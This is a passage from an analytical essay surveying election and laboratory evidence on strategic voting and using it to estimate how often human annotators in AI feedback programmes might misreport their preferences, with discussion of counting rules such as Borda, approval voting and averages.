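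Kawai and Watanabe estimated how many voters are strategic by comparing votes across many towns, using residents' age, income and education to predict their preferences. For example, suppose two towns have similar, mostly liberal residents, but one is in a liberal district and the other is in a conservative one. Each district has a liberal, a centrist and a conservative candidate. If everyone votes sincerely, the two towns should vote in much the same way. But if the liberal candidate has no chance in the conservative district, strategic liberals there will switch to the centrist. The difference between the towns' votes therefore helps estimate how many voters are strategic.

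Kawai and Watanabe estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters are strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% voted for someone other than their favourite. The two ranges differ so much because they define a strategic voter as someone who considers which candidates might tie for first place. Such a voter will usually vote for her favourite anyway, because her favourite has a chance. They call a vote for anyone else "misaligned", and the misaligned share corresponds to the overall rate of misreporting.

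The 1.4% to 4.2% is most likely a share of all voters, although their abstract reads as though it were a share of strategic voters only. The abstract of an earlier draft, Kawai and Watanabe (2010), has the same wording with slightly different numbers, and in that draft's main text, misaligned votes are 2.4% to 5.5% of all voters, or 3.0% to 7.3% of strategic voters. If the published range does refer only to strategic voters, the overall rate would be between about 0.9% and 3.6%, which is also low.

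The draft also allows a rough estimate of the conditional rate. The Japanese Communist Party won no seats and averaged 7.7% of the vote in the districts where it stood. The model predicts that it would have averaged between 8.4% and 10.2% if everyone had voted sincerely. If nobody voted Communist for strategic reasons, between 8% and 24% of the party's supporters voted for someone else.

These estimates depend on how accurately the model predicts voters' preferences. If liberals in conservative districts are more moderate than their age, income and education suggest, the model may count their sincere votes as strategic. Kawai and Watanabe also had only each town's vote totals, in which switches in opposite directions can cancel out. They report ranges partly for this reason.

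### Two votes on one German ballot

German elections come closer to showing both a person's preference and their strategic choice, because each voter casts two votes on the same ballot. The list vote goes to a party, and parties get seats in parliament roughly in proportion to their list votes. The candidate vote goes to a local candidate, and the one with the most votes in the district wins. A Green supporter can therefore give her list vote to the Greens without wasting it. If the local Green candidate has no chance, she may do better to give her candidate vote to a Social Democrat.

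Spenkuch used results from the 2005 and 2009 elections in almost 89,000 precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes. Suppose the Greens get 10% of the list vote in one precinct and 20% in another precinct of the same district, and their candidate is out of contention. If everyone votes sincerely, the candidate's share should also be about 10 percentage points higher in the second precinct. If all Green supporters are strategic, it should be no higher. Spenkuch found that where a party's list vote was 10 points higher, its hopeless candidate's share was only about 6.5 points higher. He concludes that about 65% of these candidates' supporters stayed with them and about 35% deserted.

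Both precincts vote on the same candidates, so an unusually charming or unpopular candidate doesn't distort the comparison. Supporters of candidates with a real chance of winning are the comparison group that surveys lack. For those candidates, a 10-point rise in the list vote went with a 9.9-point rise in the candidate vote. If people had often split their ballots out of carelessness or confusion, the rise in the candidate vote should have been smaller here too.

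Nobody recorded which candidates voters regarded as hopeless at the time, so Spenkuch had to decide this himself. He tried more than 25 definitions, which gave desertion rates between 28% and 41%. Some list votes may also have been strategic. He calculates that if one in ten were, the true rate of strategic voting might be about 6 percentage points higher than his estimate.

Several patterns support the view that people deserted for strategic reasons:

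- Voters were about three times as likely to desert a hopeless favourite when a candidate from an allied party was still in the race. Without an ally to support, they had less to gain.
- Desertion was more common in 2005, an election that many Germans saw as a turning point, than in 2009.
- Supporters of the second-placed candidate stayed loyal even when she was far behind. People who merely like to vote for a winner would have left her, but a strategic voter has no reason to, because any tie for first place would almost certainly involve her.

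Spenkuch (2018), in *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, used German election results to test the theory that people vote only to affect the outcome and the theory that they get satisfaction from supporting their favourite. He found that neither theory explains the main patterns in the data and that voters don't divide neatly into strategic and sincere types. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that 35% of Germans are strategic and 65% sincere.

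His earlier paper suggests this may be because most voters are capable of deserting their favourite, but do so only when the expected benefit outweighs their reluctance. A Green supporter might desert in a close race between a Social Democrat and a Christian Democrat, but stay loyal four years later when she dislikes both leading candidates. The 35% is an average over the situations German voters happened to face, so we can't assume the same rate in a feedback programme.

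### The Dresden by-election, where votes could cost a party a seat

A week and a half before the 2005 German election, a far-right party's candidate in Dresden died. The law required a by-election in her district, so its nearly 220,000 eligible voters had their vote two weeks after everyone else, when they already knew the preliminary results from the rest of the country. They could also have known that, because of a flaw in the electoral law, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) would lose a seat in parliament if it won more than about 41,000 list votes in Dresden.

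The flaw came from the way Germany divided a party's seats among the states. Enough extra votes in Dresden would have moved one of the CDU's list seats from North Rhine-Westphalia to Saxony, the state that includes Dresden. But the CDU had already won more local seats in Saxony than its list votes entitled it to, and it kept them all. The party would therefore have lost a seat in North Rhine-Westphalia without gaining one in Saxony. This gave CDU supporters a reason to vote for the party's local candidate but withhold their list votes.

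Spenkuch (2012), in *Please Don't Vote for Me*, compared the district with others in Saxony and with its own results in 2002 and 2009. The CDU's share of the list vote was about 3.6 percentage points lower than expected, and its share of the candidate vote was 4.9 points higher. The Free Democrats, its usual coalition partner, gained about 7 points in the list vote. The CDU received 38,208 list votes, down from 49,638 three years earlier. It won the local race and gained a seat.

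A general swing against the CDU can't explain why its two vote shares moved in opposite directions. Spenkuch calculates that at least 12% of eligible voters reacted strategically, though his 2013 paper gives the lower bound from his by-election study as 9%. The 12% includes a 4.8-point drop in turnout. Staying at home isn't a false report, and some people may have been away because the vote was held on a holiday weekend. Without that drop, the figure is about 7%.

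That is still a lot of people for a single seat in parliament, but they had unusual help. Newspapers covered the by-election heavily, CDU volunteers explained the situation to voters, and the Free Democrats put up posters asking people to split their votes between the two parties. Without this publicity, few people would have worked out that voting for a party could harm it.

### Putting the figures on the same denominator

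The main estimates answer different questions:

| Evidence | Estimate | Who counts as strategic | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, structural model | 63–85% | People who consider which candidates might tie | All voters |
| Japan, structural model | 1.4–4.2% | People who voted for someone other than their favourite | Most likely all voters |
| Germany, two votes | About 35% | People who deserted their favourite | Supporters of candidates out of contention |
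| Dresden by-election | At least 9–12% | People who changed a vote or stayed at home | Eligible voters in one district |
| 25 elections, surveys | 22% | People who deserted their favourite party, but not for a preferred leader | Voters in the surveys |
| United Kingdom 2024, polls | 17–33% | Tactical voters, on varying definitions | All voters |

The German figure is close to a conditional rate, while the 1.4% to 4.2% from Japan is an overall rate. If 35% of voters who prefer a hopeless candidate vote for someone else, the overall rate is about 5% when such voters make up 15% of the electorate, less than 2% when they make up 5%, and 14% when they make up 40%. The same behaviour can therefore produce most of the overall rates in the literature, depending on how many people support candidates who can't win.

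(Not everyone who backs a hopeless candidate has an opportunity in the strict sense. A Green supporter who dislikes both leading candidates equally gains nothing by deserting. Among people who do care which of the leaders wins, the German rate must be somewhat higher than 35%.)

The same arithmetic makes the highest British figure, 33%, doubtful. If 35% of voters whose favourite can't win vote for someone else, an overall rate of 17% requires about half of all voters to have such a favourite. That is conceivable in an election as fragmented as 2024's, when 43% of votes went to parties and independents other than Labour and the Conservatives, and many Labour supporters lived where Labour couldn't win. An overall rate of 33% would require 94% of voters to have a favourite who can't win. Either British voters desert such favourites far more readily than Germans do, or many of those who called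 their vote tactical had voted for their favourite.

The Japanese and German estimates still differ. If 63% to 85% of voters were strategic in Kawai and Watanabe's sense and knew that their favourite couldn't win, nearly all of them should desert their favourite. In Germany only about a third of supporters did. This may be partly because Kawai and Watanabe allow voters a wide range of beliefs about who might tie for first place, so a Communist supporter can count as strategic even if she votes Communist, as long as she thinks the party has some chance. The German figure is more useful for predicting how many people will answer falsely, because it measures desertion itself and relies on fewer assumptions about what voters believe.

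A low overall rate of misreporting can still change many results. Kawai and Watanabe estimate in their draft that, with sincere voting, Japan's main opposition party would have won between 17 and 40 more of the 175 seats they studied. Many races were close, so a few misaligned votes could decide them. In Germany, Spenkuch finds that strategic voting changes the winner in about one district in ten. These changes partly cancel out nationally. Even if Germany elected its whole parliament by district, the major parties' seat shares would move by only 2.4 percentage points on average. Similarly, false feedback could change which answer scores best for some questions while having little effect on the model's average behaviour.

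### How far elections resemble feedback programmes

The German results suggest that annotators may misreport even when each has little influence, since hardly any voter there can expect to decide a district. In the models used by Kawai and Watanabe and by Spenkuch, a strategic voter considers only which ties are more likely than others. Making every tie a thousand times less likely would not change her choice, because marking one name takes no more effort than marking another. An annotator who is already looking at two answers is in a similar position. Having little influence removes her incentive to lie only if lying has some drawback for her, such as the time it takes to work out which lie would help, or discomfort at giving a false answer.

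That discomfort may be greater in a feedback programme than in an election. A ballot asks whom the voter wants to choose, and people can openly tell friends that they voted for their second choice. A feedback form usually asks which answer is better, so knowingly naming the worse one is a lie. This difference is a reason to expect less misreporting from annotators than from voters in an otherwise similar situation, though we can't tell from election data how much it matters.

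The stakes are usually lower in chatbot feedback as well. An election decides who governs, while most comparisons of chatbot answers concern things like the clarity of an explanation. The higher desertion rate in 2005 suggests that people misreport more when they care more about the result. People might therefore misreport more in a feedback programme on how a chatbot should discuss abortion than in one on how it should format a recipe. But thousands of people changed their votes in the Dresden by-election when at most a seat or two depended on them, so the stakes need not be enormous.

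Voters also have far more information than annotators. They can look up polls and past results, and parties tell them who can win. An annotator normally sees two answers and no running total, so she may not know whether the kind of answer she prefers is winning. Researchers can measure the effect of such information more directly in experiments on polls, where they control what voters know.

Voters have also had time to learn. Until March 1990, East Germans could only approve a single list of candidates. Spenkuch estimates that in December 1990, in the first national election after reunification, they were almost 16 percentage points less likely to vote strategically than West Germans, who had used the two-vote ballot since 1953. By 2005 the gap had disappeared. Other things changed in East Germany over those years, but incomes, for example, caught up much too slowly to explain the whole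 change. People apparently needed several elections, each with published results, to learn even a fairly simple strategy.

Annotators get much more practice than voters but may learn less from it, because someone can compare hundreds of answers in a week without ever finding out how her choices affected the model. It is also harder for annotators to find a misreport that helps them. A voter only has to abandon a candidate who can't win, but Dora, the annotator who wanted answer a to win, had to rank the worst answer above two decent ones.

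A public vote on a chatbot's rules would be much closer to an election, especially if the organiser published running totals and repeated the vote every year. Participants could see which proposals had no chance and switch to their favourite among the others, as supporters of small parties do. The German figure of 35% is a reasonable first guess there for people whose favourite proposal is clearly losing. It is almost certainly too high for an annotator like Katya, who didn't know whose model she was training.

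## What people know about the other participants

An annotator who hopes to gain from a false answer must know or guess how other people will answer. In the laboratory, this knowledge makes a large difference. When players in a small committee knew only what the others wanted, about one in seven cast a false ballot that could win them a better result. When they also saw the others' votes, half of those who could gain from a false ballot cast one. In real election campaigns, extra information about who is winning has had little or no effect. Some people answer falsely even when they know nothing about the others.

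### One informed player on a committee

*(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2009) tested whether real people find the kind of false ballot that helped Dora. Each committee had three players, who ranked four options the same way as Dora, Emil and Faye. Each player gave the options 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the option with the most points won, as under the Borda count.

Kube and Puppe created these preferences with money. A player in Dora's position earned €4.20 if a won, €2.70 for b, €0.90 for c and nothing for d. If everyone ranked sincerely, b won, so a successful false ranking earned her an extra €1.50.

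The 144 participants, almost all of them students, played three rounds in changing committees and took each position once. They saw the results only at the end, so they couldn't learn from one round to the next. Only the player in Dora's position received information about the others. In half of the sessions she learned their preferences and then all three voted at once. In the other half she also saw the other two ballots before she filled in her own. Kube and Puppe's percentages correspond to these counts:

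| What the informed player did | Knew only the others' preferences | Also saw their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the options sincerely | 17 of 72 | 28 of 72 |
| Gave a false ranking that could win her a better result | 10 of 72 | 24 of 72 |
| Ranked the likely winner above her favourite | 34 of 72 | No such pattern |
| Did something else | 11 of 72 | 20 of 72 |

Of the 72 players who saw the votes, the 10 in the left-hand column gave a ranking that would have made a win if the other two had voted sincerely. They were 11.1% of these informed players under one set of payoffs and 16.7% under the other. Because the other players didn't always vote sincerely, only 47 of the 72 could improve on a sincere ballot, and the percentages in the right-hand column are out of those 47. Twenty-four of them did improve on it, 50% under one set of payoffs and 52.4% under the other. Overall, that was about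 51% of the players who could improve and 33% of all 72.

The experiment used two sets of payoffs to test whether fairness discouraged people from manipulating the result. In one, all three players earned the same if a won, and in the other they earned the same if b won. The rate of manipulation did not differ significantly between the two, and hardly anyone mentioned equal payoffs when explaining their votes.

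The 50% may not be an upper bound for real votes, although Kube and Puppe regard it as one because real votes are more complicated and involve less experienced people. Their players had one attempt in the informed position and no feedback, whereas East Germans became much more strategic over several elections. A participant who votes in the same programme every month could eventually do better than a student who sees the problem once.

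### Backing the likely winner

Nearly half of the players who knew only the others' preferences (34 of 72, or 47%) ranked b first, above their own favourite, although b would have won if everyone had been sincere. This was almost the opposite of what Dora did. Most of these players only swapped a and b.

They were guarding against unexpected votes. If the informed player uses Dora's ranking and the others are sincere, a gets 9 points and b and c get 8 each, so one unexpected ballot can change the winner. If Emil swaps a and c on his ballot, c wins and the informed player earns €0.90. If she puts b first instead, b gets 11 points and a and c get 8 each, so b can still win if someone votes unexpectedly. One participant explained that b "already received many points from the other members" and that he wanted to avoid his third and fourth choices.

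This caution was reasonable. If a sincere vote is certain to bring her b, and a false one brings her either a or c, the false vote is better on average only if it succeeds more than 55% of the time. Between 63% and 75% of uninformed votes were sincere, depending on the counting method, so both of the other players were sincere only about 40% to 56% of the time. When the informed player could see the votes, she no longer faced this uncertainty, and the pattern disappeared. That is good evidence that people were responding to uncertainty and had no general wish to conform.

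These cautious ballots are also strategic misreports, since the players ranked the options falsely to protect a result they liked. If we include them, 61% of players who knew only the others' preferences misreported strategically. Cautious ballots affect the shared result differently from Dora's because they add support to the option that was already ahead. If most people already preferred the one-line mention of the Pell Grant, the student who marked it above the full explanation would have this effect. The developer would then see more agreement than exists, and nothing in the data would look suspicious.

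### False answers from people who know nothing

The players in Emil's and Faye's positions knew only their own preferences, so they had no way to work out a useful lie. Even so, 25% of them ranked the options falsely in the first round, excluding people who said they had chosen at random. Across all votes by uninformed players, the figure was 37%.

In 2008, Kube and Puppe tested whether these players ranked the options falsely because they suspected someone else of having inside information and wanted to spoil that person's plans. They had 96 new participants play one round in which nobody knew anything about the others and everybody was aware of that. About 27% of the players in Emil's and Faye's positions still ranked the options falsely, so suspicion was not the reason. In Dora's position, 19% did, compared with 69% when she had information. Across all 96 players, the rate was about 24%.

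Kube and Puppe suggest that people who have taken the trouble to come to a laboratory want to do something there, and that copying the preferences on the screen feels like doing nothing. They mention another experiment in which about 22% of participants destroyed someone else's money, apparently just because they could.

This control group is the clearest measure of baseline insincerity in voting, and we can use it to check the count of strategic ballots. Among players who knew the others' preferences but not their votes, 76% ranked the options falsely. Among players in the same position who had no information, 19% did. The difference, 57 percentage points, is attributable to strategy and is close to the 61% we get by classifying the ballots one by one.

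A ranking of four options contains six comparisons, and swapping two neighbouring options makes the whole ranking insincere. If every false ranking in the control group contained just one such swap, only 4% of the comparisons would be false. So although about a quarter of that group's rankings were false, it doesn't follow that a quarter of an annotator's clicks are false for the same reason. An annotator also judges answers by her own taste, which probably leaves less room for playing around than a list of payoffs does.

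### Polls in three-way votes

A poll before a larger vote is more common than a committee of three with one informed member. Tyszler and Schram (2011), in *Information and Strategic Voting*, studied the effect of such polls in groups of 12. Their 288 students voted in 40 elections with three options, and the option with the most votes won. Each person earned 10 points if their favourite won, 1 point if their least favourite won, and either 3 or 8 points, depending on the group, if their second choice won. The computer randomly assigned new preferences before every election, and in half of the groups everyone then learned how many people held each ranking.

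When the second choice was worth only 3 points, it received 5% of votes without information about the other participants and 17% with that information. When it was worth 8 points, its share rose from 19% to 25%, which could have been chance.

The 19% is surprisingly high for people who didn't know what the others wanted. Without that knowledge, a sincere vote is the best choice on average if the others are sincere, however much the second choice is worth. Tyszler and Schram's model treats these insincere votes as errors, which people make more often when they have less to lose. We should therefore expect more baseline insincerity when someone finds two answers nearly equally good, which is also when a false answer does the least harm.

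Information also changed who misreported. People whose favourite had the least support voted for their second choice more than half the time, while supporters of the most popular option almost never did. The students didn't become more strategic over the 40 elections. The false votes mostly helped the group settle on the option with the most support, which won 93% to 96% of elections with information and 72% to 88% without it.

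A second set of experiments shows how strongly people are drawn to whatever is leading. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, analysed votes that Tal, Meir and Gal had collected from 595 people. Each person saw a somewhat unreliable poll on three candidates and cast one vote, up to 20 times with different polls. A win for the favourite paid 10 cents, a win for the second choice 5 cents, and a win for the worst candidate nothing. Voting for the second choice could pay only if the favourite was last in the poll. The counts of actual votes that Fairstein and colleagues publish give these rates:

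| Order in the poll | Could a vote for the second choice pay? | Share who voted for it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst, favourite, second choice | No | 9% |
| Second choice, favourite, worst | No | 44% |
| Worst, second choice, favourite | Yes | 45% |
| Second choice, worst, favourite | Yes | 65% |

The first two rows are the comparison group. If we compare polls with the same leader, strategy explains about 36 of the 45 percentage points when the worst candidate leads, and about 21 of the 65 when the second choice leads. Many people seem to vote for a leader they find acceptable, whether or not this helps them. When the worst candidate led, 15% to 19% voted for that candidate, which could never benefit them.

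Fairstein and colleagues report that Tal, Meir and Gal found that only 10% to 15% of people always voted truthfully. About 40% often switched to their second choice when their favourite was last, and about half also tended to vote for their second choice when it was leading. A rule of thumb, under which people vote for whichever of the top two or three candidates they like best, predicted their votes better than a model in which people calculate their expected gains.

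The polls described electorates of 8 to about 10,000 voters. Fairstein and colleagues found signs that people gave more weight to their own preferences in the smallest groups, where one vote matters most. This fits the German evidence that people misreport even when they have little influence.

### What people learn from past results

Feedback programmes seldom publish polls, but they may publish results that people can learn from. Granic (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, put 336 people into groups of seven that voted on the same four options eight times. In each group, a majority of four agreed on the worst option but were split between two favourites. The other three members liked that worst option best. The fourth option was everybody's second choice. Half of the groups knew everyone's preferences, and the rest saw only the results of earlier votes.

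When each person could vote for just one option, both kinds of information mattered. Among members of the majority, the share who voted for their favourite changed like this:

| | First two votes | Last two votes |
|---|---|---|
| Knew everyone's preferences | 44% | 16% |
| Saw only past results | 89% | 60% |

People who saw only results almost always voted sincerely at first. Watching their worst option win for a few rounds persuaded many of them to switch, but they switched to the wrong option. The compromise that everyone ranked second won 54% of the time in groups that knew the preferences, but only 9% of the time in groups that saw only results. The compromise was nobody's first choice, so it got hardly any votes in the early rounds and seemed to have no chance of winning.

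Under the Borda count, knowing the preferences made little difference. People ranked the options sincerely 42.0% of the time when they knew them and 46.5% when they didn't, and the compromise won more than 70% of votes either way. Everyone's second choice collects points from the start, so past results already reveal how popular it is. (When people could approve of as many options as they liked, 87% of ballots were sincere with full information and 96% without, although under that rule several different ballots count as sincere.)

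Confusion alone doesn't explain the high rate of false rankings under the Borda count. On more than a fifth of ballots, people ranked their favourite first but moved their worst option off the bottom, which pushes a rival down much as Dora did. They often changed their rankings between votes, and mostly used this tactic when their favourite was competing with the compromise. Granic's uninformed groups therefore can't be used to measure baseline insincerity, because eight rounds of results gave them plenty of information to act on.

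### Polls in real campaigns

Laboratory players care about an option only because the experimenter pays for it. Meffert and Gschwend (2011), in *Polls, coalition signals and strategic voting*, used people's actual party preferences instead. In January 2006, as campaigns began in two German states, they asked students to read campaign news on a computer and then vote as they would in one of the two elections. The parties and their policies were real, but the researchers had changed the polls. Some participants saw polls in which the small party they liked best was safely above the 5% needed to enter parliament or comfortably placed. To give the others a reason to vote strategically, the researchers showed them polls in which that party might miss the threshold or was level with its small rivals.

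Of the 200 participants who were eligible to vote in Germany, 48 (24%) voted for a party other than their favourite. Only 10 of the 48 gave a reason related to polls or the parties' chances. All 10 had seen a close poll, as we would expect of strategic voters. But insincere votes overall were about as common after safe polls (24.6%) as after close ones (23.7%).

Comparing the two groups therefore suggests that strategy explains none of the votes, while people's stated reasons suggest that it explains about 7% of votes after a close poll. Only 65 people saw a safe poll, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points, and people don't always write down their real reasons. Still, most of the insincere votes clearly had other causes. Participants were more likely to vote for a party other than their favourite if they liked another party almost as much, or if they didn't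 usually vote for the same party.

Participants' beliefs also mattered more than the polls. Those who thought their party had no chance were much more likely to desert it, whichever poll they had seen. Most participants were too optimistic, expecting their preferred small party to do roughly two or three points better than its poll.

Blais, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Information on Party Strength and Strategic Voting*, ran a much larger test during Canada's 2015 federal election. They chose 5,090 people who had a clear opportunity to vote strategically, because they intended to vote for a party in third place or worse in their constituency and their second choice was one of the top two. A random group saw estimates of each party's share of the vote in their own constituency, another saw national estimates, and a control group saw neither.

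The information had no effect. On a scale where 0 means certain to stay with the favourite and 1 means certain to switch to the second choice, the average was 0.33 in the control group, 0.33 in the group given local estimates and 0.32 in the group given national ones. With so many people, a shift of even 0.02 would probably have shown up. After the election, 1,194 of the participants reported how they had voted. About 16% of the control group had switched to their second choice, compared with 16% and 18% of the other two groups. This comparison is less precise and can't rule out an increase of about five percentage points.

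### Why the laboratory and the field differ

The two kinds of experiment measure different things. Tyszler and Schram compared people who knew the distribution of preferences with people who knew nothing about it. The Canadian control group had already seen weeks of campaign news, and many of them must have known that their party was weak. Giving Canadian voters one more set of numbers changed nothing, but they may still have been using what they already knew. German voters deserted hopeless candidates about 35% of the time without being given any information by an experimenter.

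The Canadian sample also left out some of the most strategic voters. Blais, Loewen and colleagues point out that anyone who had already decided to vote for a second choice would have named that party when asked how they intended to vote. The remaining voters had not yet switched, although only 18% were absolutely certain of their vote.

The estimates also came without any explanation of how to use them. A voter had to notice that her party was third, conclude that it couldn't win, and decide that this was a reason to change her vote. In the Dresden by-election, newspapers and party volunteers had explained the strategy to voters. Blais, Loewen and colleagues suggest that voters may respond better to a plain statement that their party can't win, or to what their friends intend to do. They also considered whether people had ignored the estimates, but those who spent longer on the survey didn't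 respond to them any more than the rest.

Loyalty is probably another part of the explanation. A student who earns €4.20 from option a has no history with it and loses only money by abandoning it. In Canada, people who identified strongly with a party were less willing to desert it. When giving feedback on an AI model, people might give up a preference for bullet points as easily as laboratory players give up an option, but find it harder to abandon their preferred answer on abortion or religion.

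### What participants in AI training can see

Most annotators, like Katya, see only isolated comparisons. They are in a similar position to Kube and Puppe's uninformed players, so we should expect them to give some false answers, but few as part of a strategy.

She can still learn something from the answers themselves. If they come from the current version of the model and repeatedly leave out financial aid, she can guess which way the model leans. She may also know roughly what most people like. That puts her closer to the players who knew the others' preferences but not their votes, though her knowledge is much vaguer. Few of those players managed to promote their favourite, but many backed the option they expected to win. If annotators behave similarly, they will more often misreport to agree with the presumed majority than to promote their own favourite.

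Participants learn much more about each other's votes from a live tally. In a public vote on a chatbot's rules, someone who votes late can see how others voted, as could the players who manipulated the result in half of the cases where this was possible. In a large vote, however, her own ballot will rarely decide the result, so the count works more like a poll. In the experiment that Fairstein and colleagues analysed, participants whose favourite was last voted for their second choice 45% to 65% of the time, partly because some followed the leader. The German rate of 35% is still the better guide where people feel strongly about the options.

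Published results have a slower effect, because participants can use them only in the next round. Results from Granic's groups suggest that answers could be nearly all sincere at first, but that many could become insincere after a few rounds in which the same people kept losing. The effect depends heavily on what the company publishes. If it reports only how many people ranked each proposal first, supporters of losing proposals may overlook a compromise that most people would accept.

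Chatbot leaderboards publish detailed rankings, but the models are unnamed when people vote. A voter who knows that her favourite is in fourth place can't use this information unless she recognises the models, as the manipulators in Fleisig and colleagues' simulation also had to do.

Ordinary users mainly see earlier versions of the model. A student who notices that the assistant no longer mentions the Pell Grant can tell that answers with the grant have lost, but not by how much. She also can't tell whether other users' feedback was the cause, since the developer's own written rules might have had the same effect. Her most obvious response is to give a thumbs-down whenever the grant is missing, which is sincere. To gain from misreporting, she would need to know which second-best answer still had a chance. In the experiments above, people who learned about the others knew far more, because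 they saw preferences, votes or shares of support.

A company could reduce strategic answers by keeping counts secret until a vote closes. But people also use such information to find an option that many can accept. In Tyszler and Schram's groups, the most popular option won more often when people knew each other's preferences, and in Granic's single-vote groups, the compromise rarely won without that knowledge. Secrecy would also become less effective in a programme that runs for years, since each new version of the model gives participants a rough idea of who won the last round.

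## How the counting rule changes behaviour

People with the same preferences and the same information misreport far more under some counting rules than under others. They do so most readily when they can easily see which false answer would help. A rule that removes the reason to lie reduces false answers but doesn't come close to eliminating them. In a laboratory vote on budgets, 6% of reports were sincere when the rule averaged everyone's numbers, and 19% were sincere when it used a version of the median.

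### One vote, a list of approvals or a full ranking

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality rule, approval voting and the Borda count in the laboratory. Under plurality rule, each person votes for one option, while under approval voting, each person approves as many as she likes. Bassi analysed the votes with a level-k model, which classes people by how many steps ahead they think. One-step voters respond to the votes they expect from people with no strategy, two-step voters respond to one-step voters, and so on.

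Plurality rule produced the most sincere votes. It also led people to cast a best response most often, meaning a vote that gets a person the best result she can achieve given how the others vote. The two can go together because voting for your favourite is often the best response. The Borda count produced the most insincere votes, but the people who cast them mostly didn't find the best response. Approval voting was between the other two on both measures.

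The Borda count probably did worst partly because it gives people more ways and more reasons to be insincere. With four options, a person can vote in four ways under plurality rule but can submit 24 rankings under the Borda count. *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, a simulation study of eight voting rules, found the Borda count among the most vulnerable to strategic voting. Someone whose favourite has a close rival can often help it win by "burying" the rival, as Dora did. But other people may be burying options too, so it's hard to tell which false ranking will work. Kube and Puppe's players had the same difficulty until they saw the other ballots.

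People don't always vote most sincerely under plurality rule. In Granic's informed groups, where the majority was split between two favourites, majority members ended up voting sincerely far less often under plurality rule than people did under the Borda count. Under plurality rule, people have little reason to lie when their favourite can win, but a strong and obvious reason when it can't. The counting rule therefore affects both how many people could gain by lying and how many of them do lie.

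Pairwise feedback on AI answers produces the same ranking as the Borda count, but each question looks like a vote between two options, where answering truthfully is the best strategy. To copy Dora's false ranking, an annotator would have to notice that the comparisons are connected and then answer several of them falsely. I therefore expect fewer strategic misreports from pairwise clicks than from Borda ballots in a laboratory.

 

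### When the best strategy is too hard to find

*Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009) tested the same people under several voting rules. The 734 participants, in groups of about 21 or 63, voted four times in a row under each rule and saw the results after every vote. The five candidates were at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a scale from 0 to 20. Each participant also had a position on the scale and earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between that position and the winner's.

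Under plurality rule, people quickly learned to abandon hopeless candidates. Sincere voting predicted 69% of votes in the first election but only 45% in the fourth. By then, a rule of thumb, voting for whichever of the top two candidates you prefer, predicted 80%. This rule leads to almost the same votes as a full calculation of expected earnings, so people could vote strategically without doing the calculation.

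The calculation is harder when the top two candidates go through to a second round. A voter at position 7 earns 19 euros if the candidate at 6 wins, 17 if the one at 10 wins and 13 if the one at 14 wins. The centrist at 10 would beat either of the others in a second round. If the centrist is eliminated, the other two have equal chances, so she earns 16 euros on average. She should therefore vote for the centrist in the first round, even though her favourite has a good chance of reaching the second. About 80% of voters in this position, or in the matching one on the other side, voted for their favourite anyway. For most participants, voting strategically only meant abandoning candidates who had no chance.

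Some groups also used the single transferable vote, in which people rank the candidates, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and that candidate's ballots pass to each voter's next choice. Only about 10% of the pairs of candidates on these ballots were ranked contrary to the voter's true preference. Blais and colleagues considered the best strategy too complex to compute, so their data can't show how many people missed a chance to gain by misreporting. Although most pairs were ranked sincerely, the centrist, who would have beaten every other candidate head to head, never won under this rule, but won 79% of the elections held under approval voting.

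Dora's trick is more like the two-round calculation than like dropping a hopeless candidate, so annotators who behave like these voters will rarely find it.

### Approving written principles

Approval voting lets people act strategically without saying anything false. In the same experiment, Blais and colleagues tested a simple strategy in which a voter approves every candidate she likes better than the leader, and approves the leader only if she prefers the leader to the runner-up. This strategy correctly predicted about 87% of people's decisions to approve or reject a candidate. Yet people approved the candidate they liked less and rejected the one they liked more in only 1.5% of pairs of candidates.

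Suppose a company asks the public to approve or reject three draft principles for its college-admissions assistant: explain the Pell Grant in full, mention it in one line, or leave it out. The company will adopt the principle with the most approvals. A student prefers them in that order. If leaving it out is ahead, she approves both of the others. If the one-line mention is ahead and the full explanation is second, she approves only the full explanation. She changes her answer about the one-line mention for strategic reasons, but neither ballot misstates her order of preference. If the company instead asked her to choose between the full explanation and the one-line mention, she could help the one-line mention only by misreporting which she prefers.

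Approval voting produces few misreports partly because "approve" has no exact meaning. The company still can't treat approvals as a fixed measure of support, since people approve more or fewer principles depending on which ones they think are winning.

The incentive to misreport comes from competition between the principles. If the company instead adopts every principle that more than half of participants approve, each principle gets a separate yes-or-no vote. A participant then has no reason to answer falsely, unless her opinion of one principle depends on which others pass.

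### Why averages reward exaggeration

Numerical answers give people more room to exaggerate. Suppose five people say how much detail an assistant should give about financial aid, on a scale from 0 to 100. They want 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, so the average is 50. If Ines, who wants 60, reports 100 instead, the average rises to 58, closer to what she wants. The median stays at 50 because her answer was already above it.

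Ines needs to know only that the average is below 60. She doesn't need to know who wants what, or to find an unusual ranking. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) makes a similar comparison for people who assess one another's work. A reviewer can use the same strategy regardless of how good her own work is when the system averages scores, but when it combines rankings, she has to consider how her work compares with the work she is ranking.

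The others can exaggerate too. If the people who want 20 and 40 report 0, and those who want 60 and 80 report 100, the average goes back to 50. The person who wants 50 gets it by telling the truth. Four of the five have misreported, and none of them can do better by changing their answer. The average is the same as if everyone had told the truth.

Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, calculated how far such exaggeration can move the average in a large group. If the sincere average is m on a scale from 0 to 1, the strategic result lies between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. When the sincere average is 0.5, the result is between about 0.29 and 0.71, a shift of at most about 0.21, even if almost everyone misreports.

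The result shifts when one side has more room to exaggerate. Suppose 80% of students want 10 points of detail and 20% want 100. The sincere average is 28. The first group can lower its reports to 0, but the second already reports the maximum, so the strategic average is 20. The median is 10, which is further from the sincere average.

In other cases the median is closer to the sincere average than the strategic average is. In Renault and Trannoy's example, 60% of people want values spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% want exactly 0.4. The sincere average is 0.28, the median about 0.33 and the strategic average 0.4.

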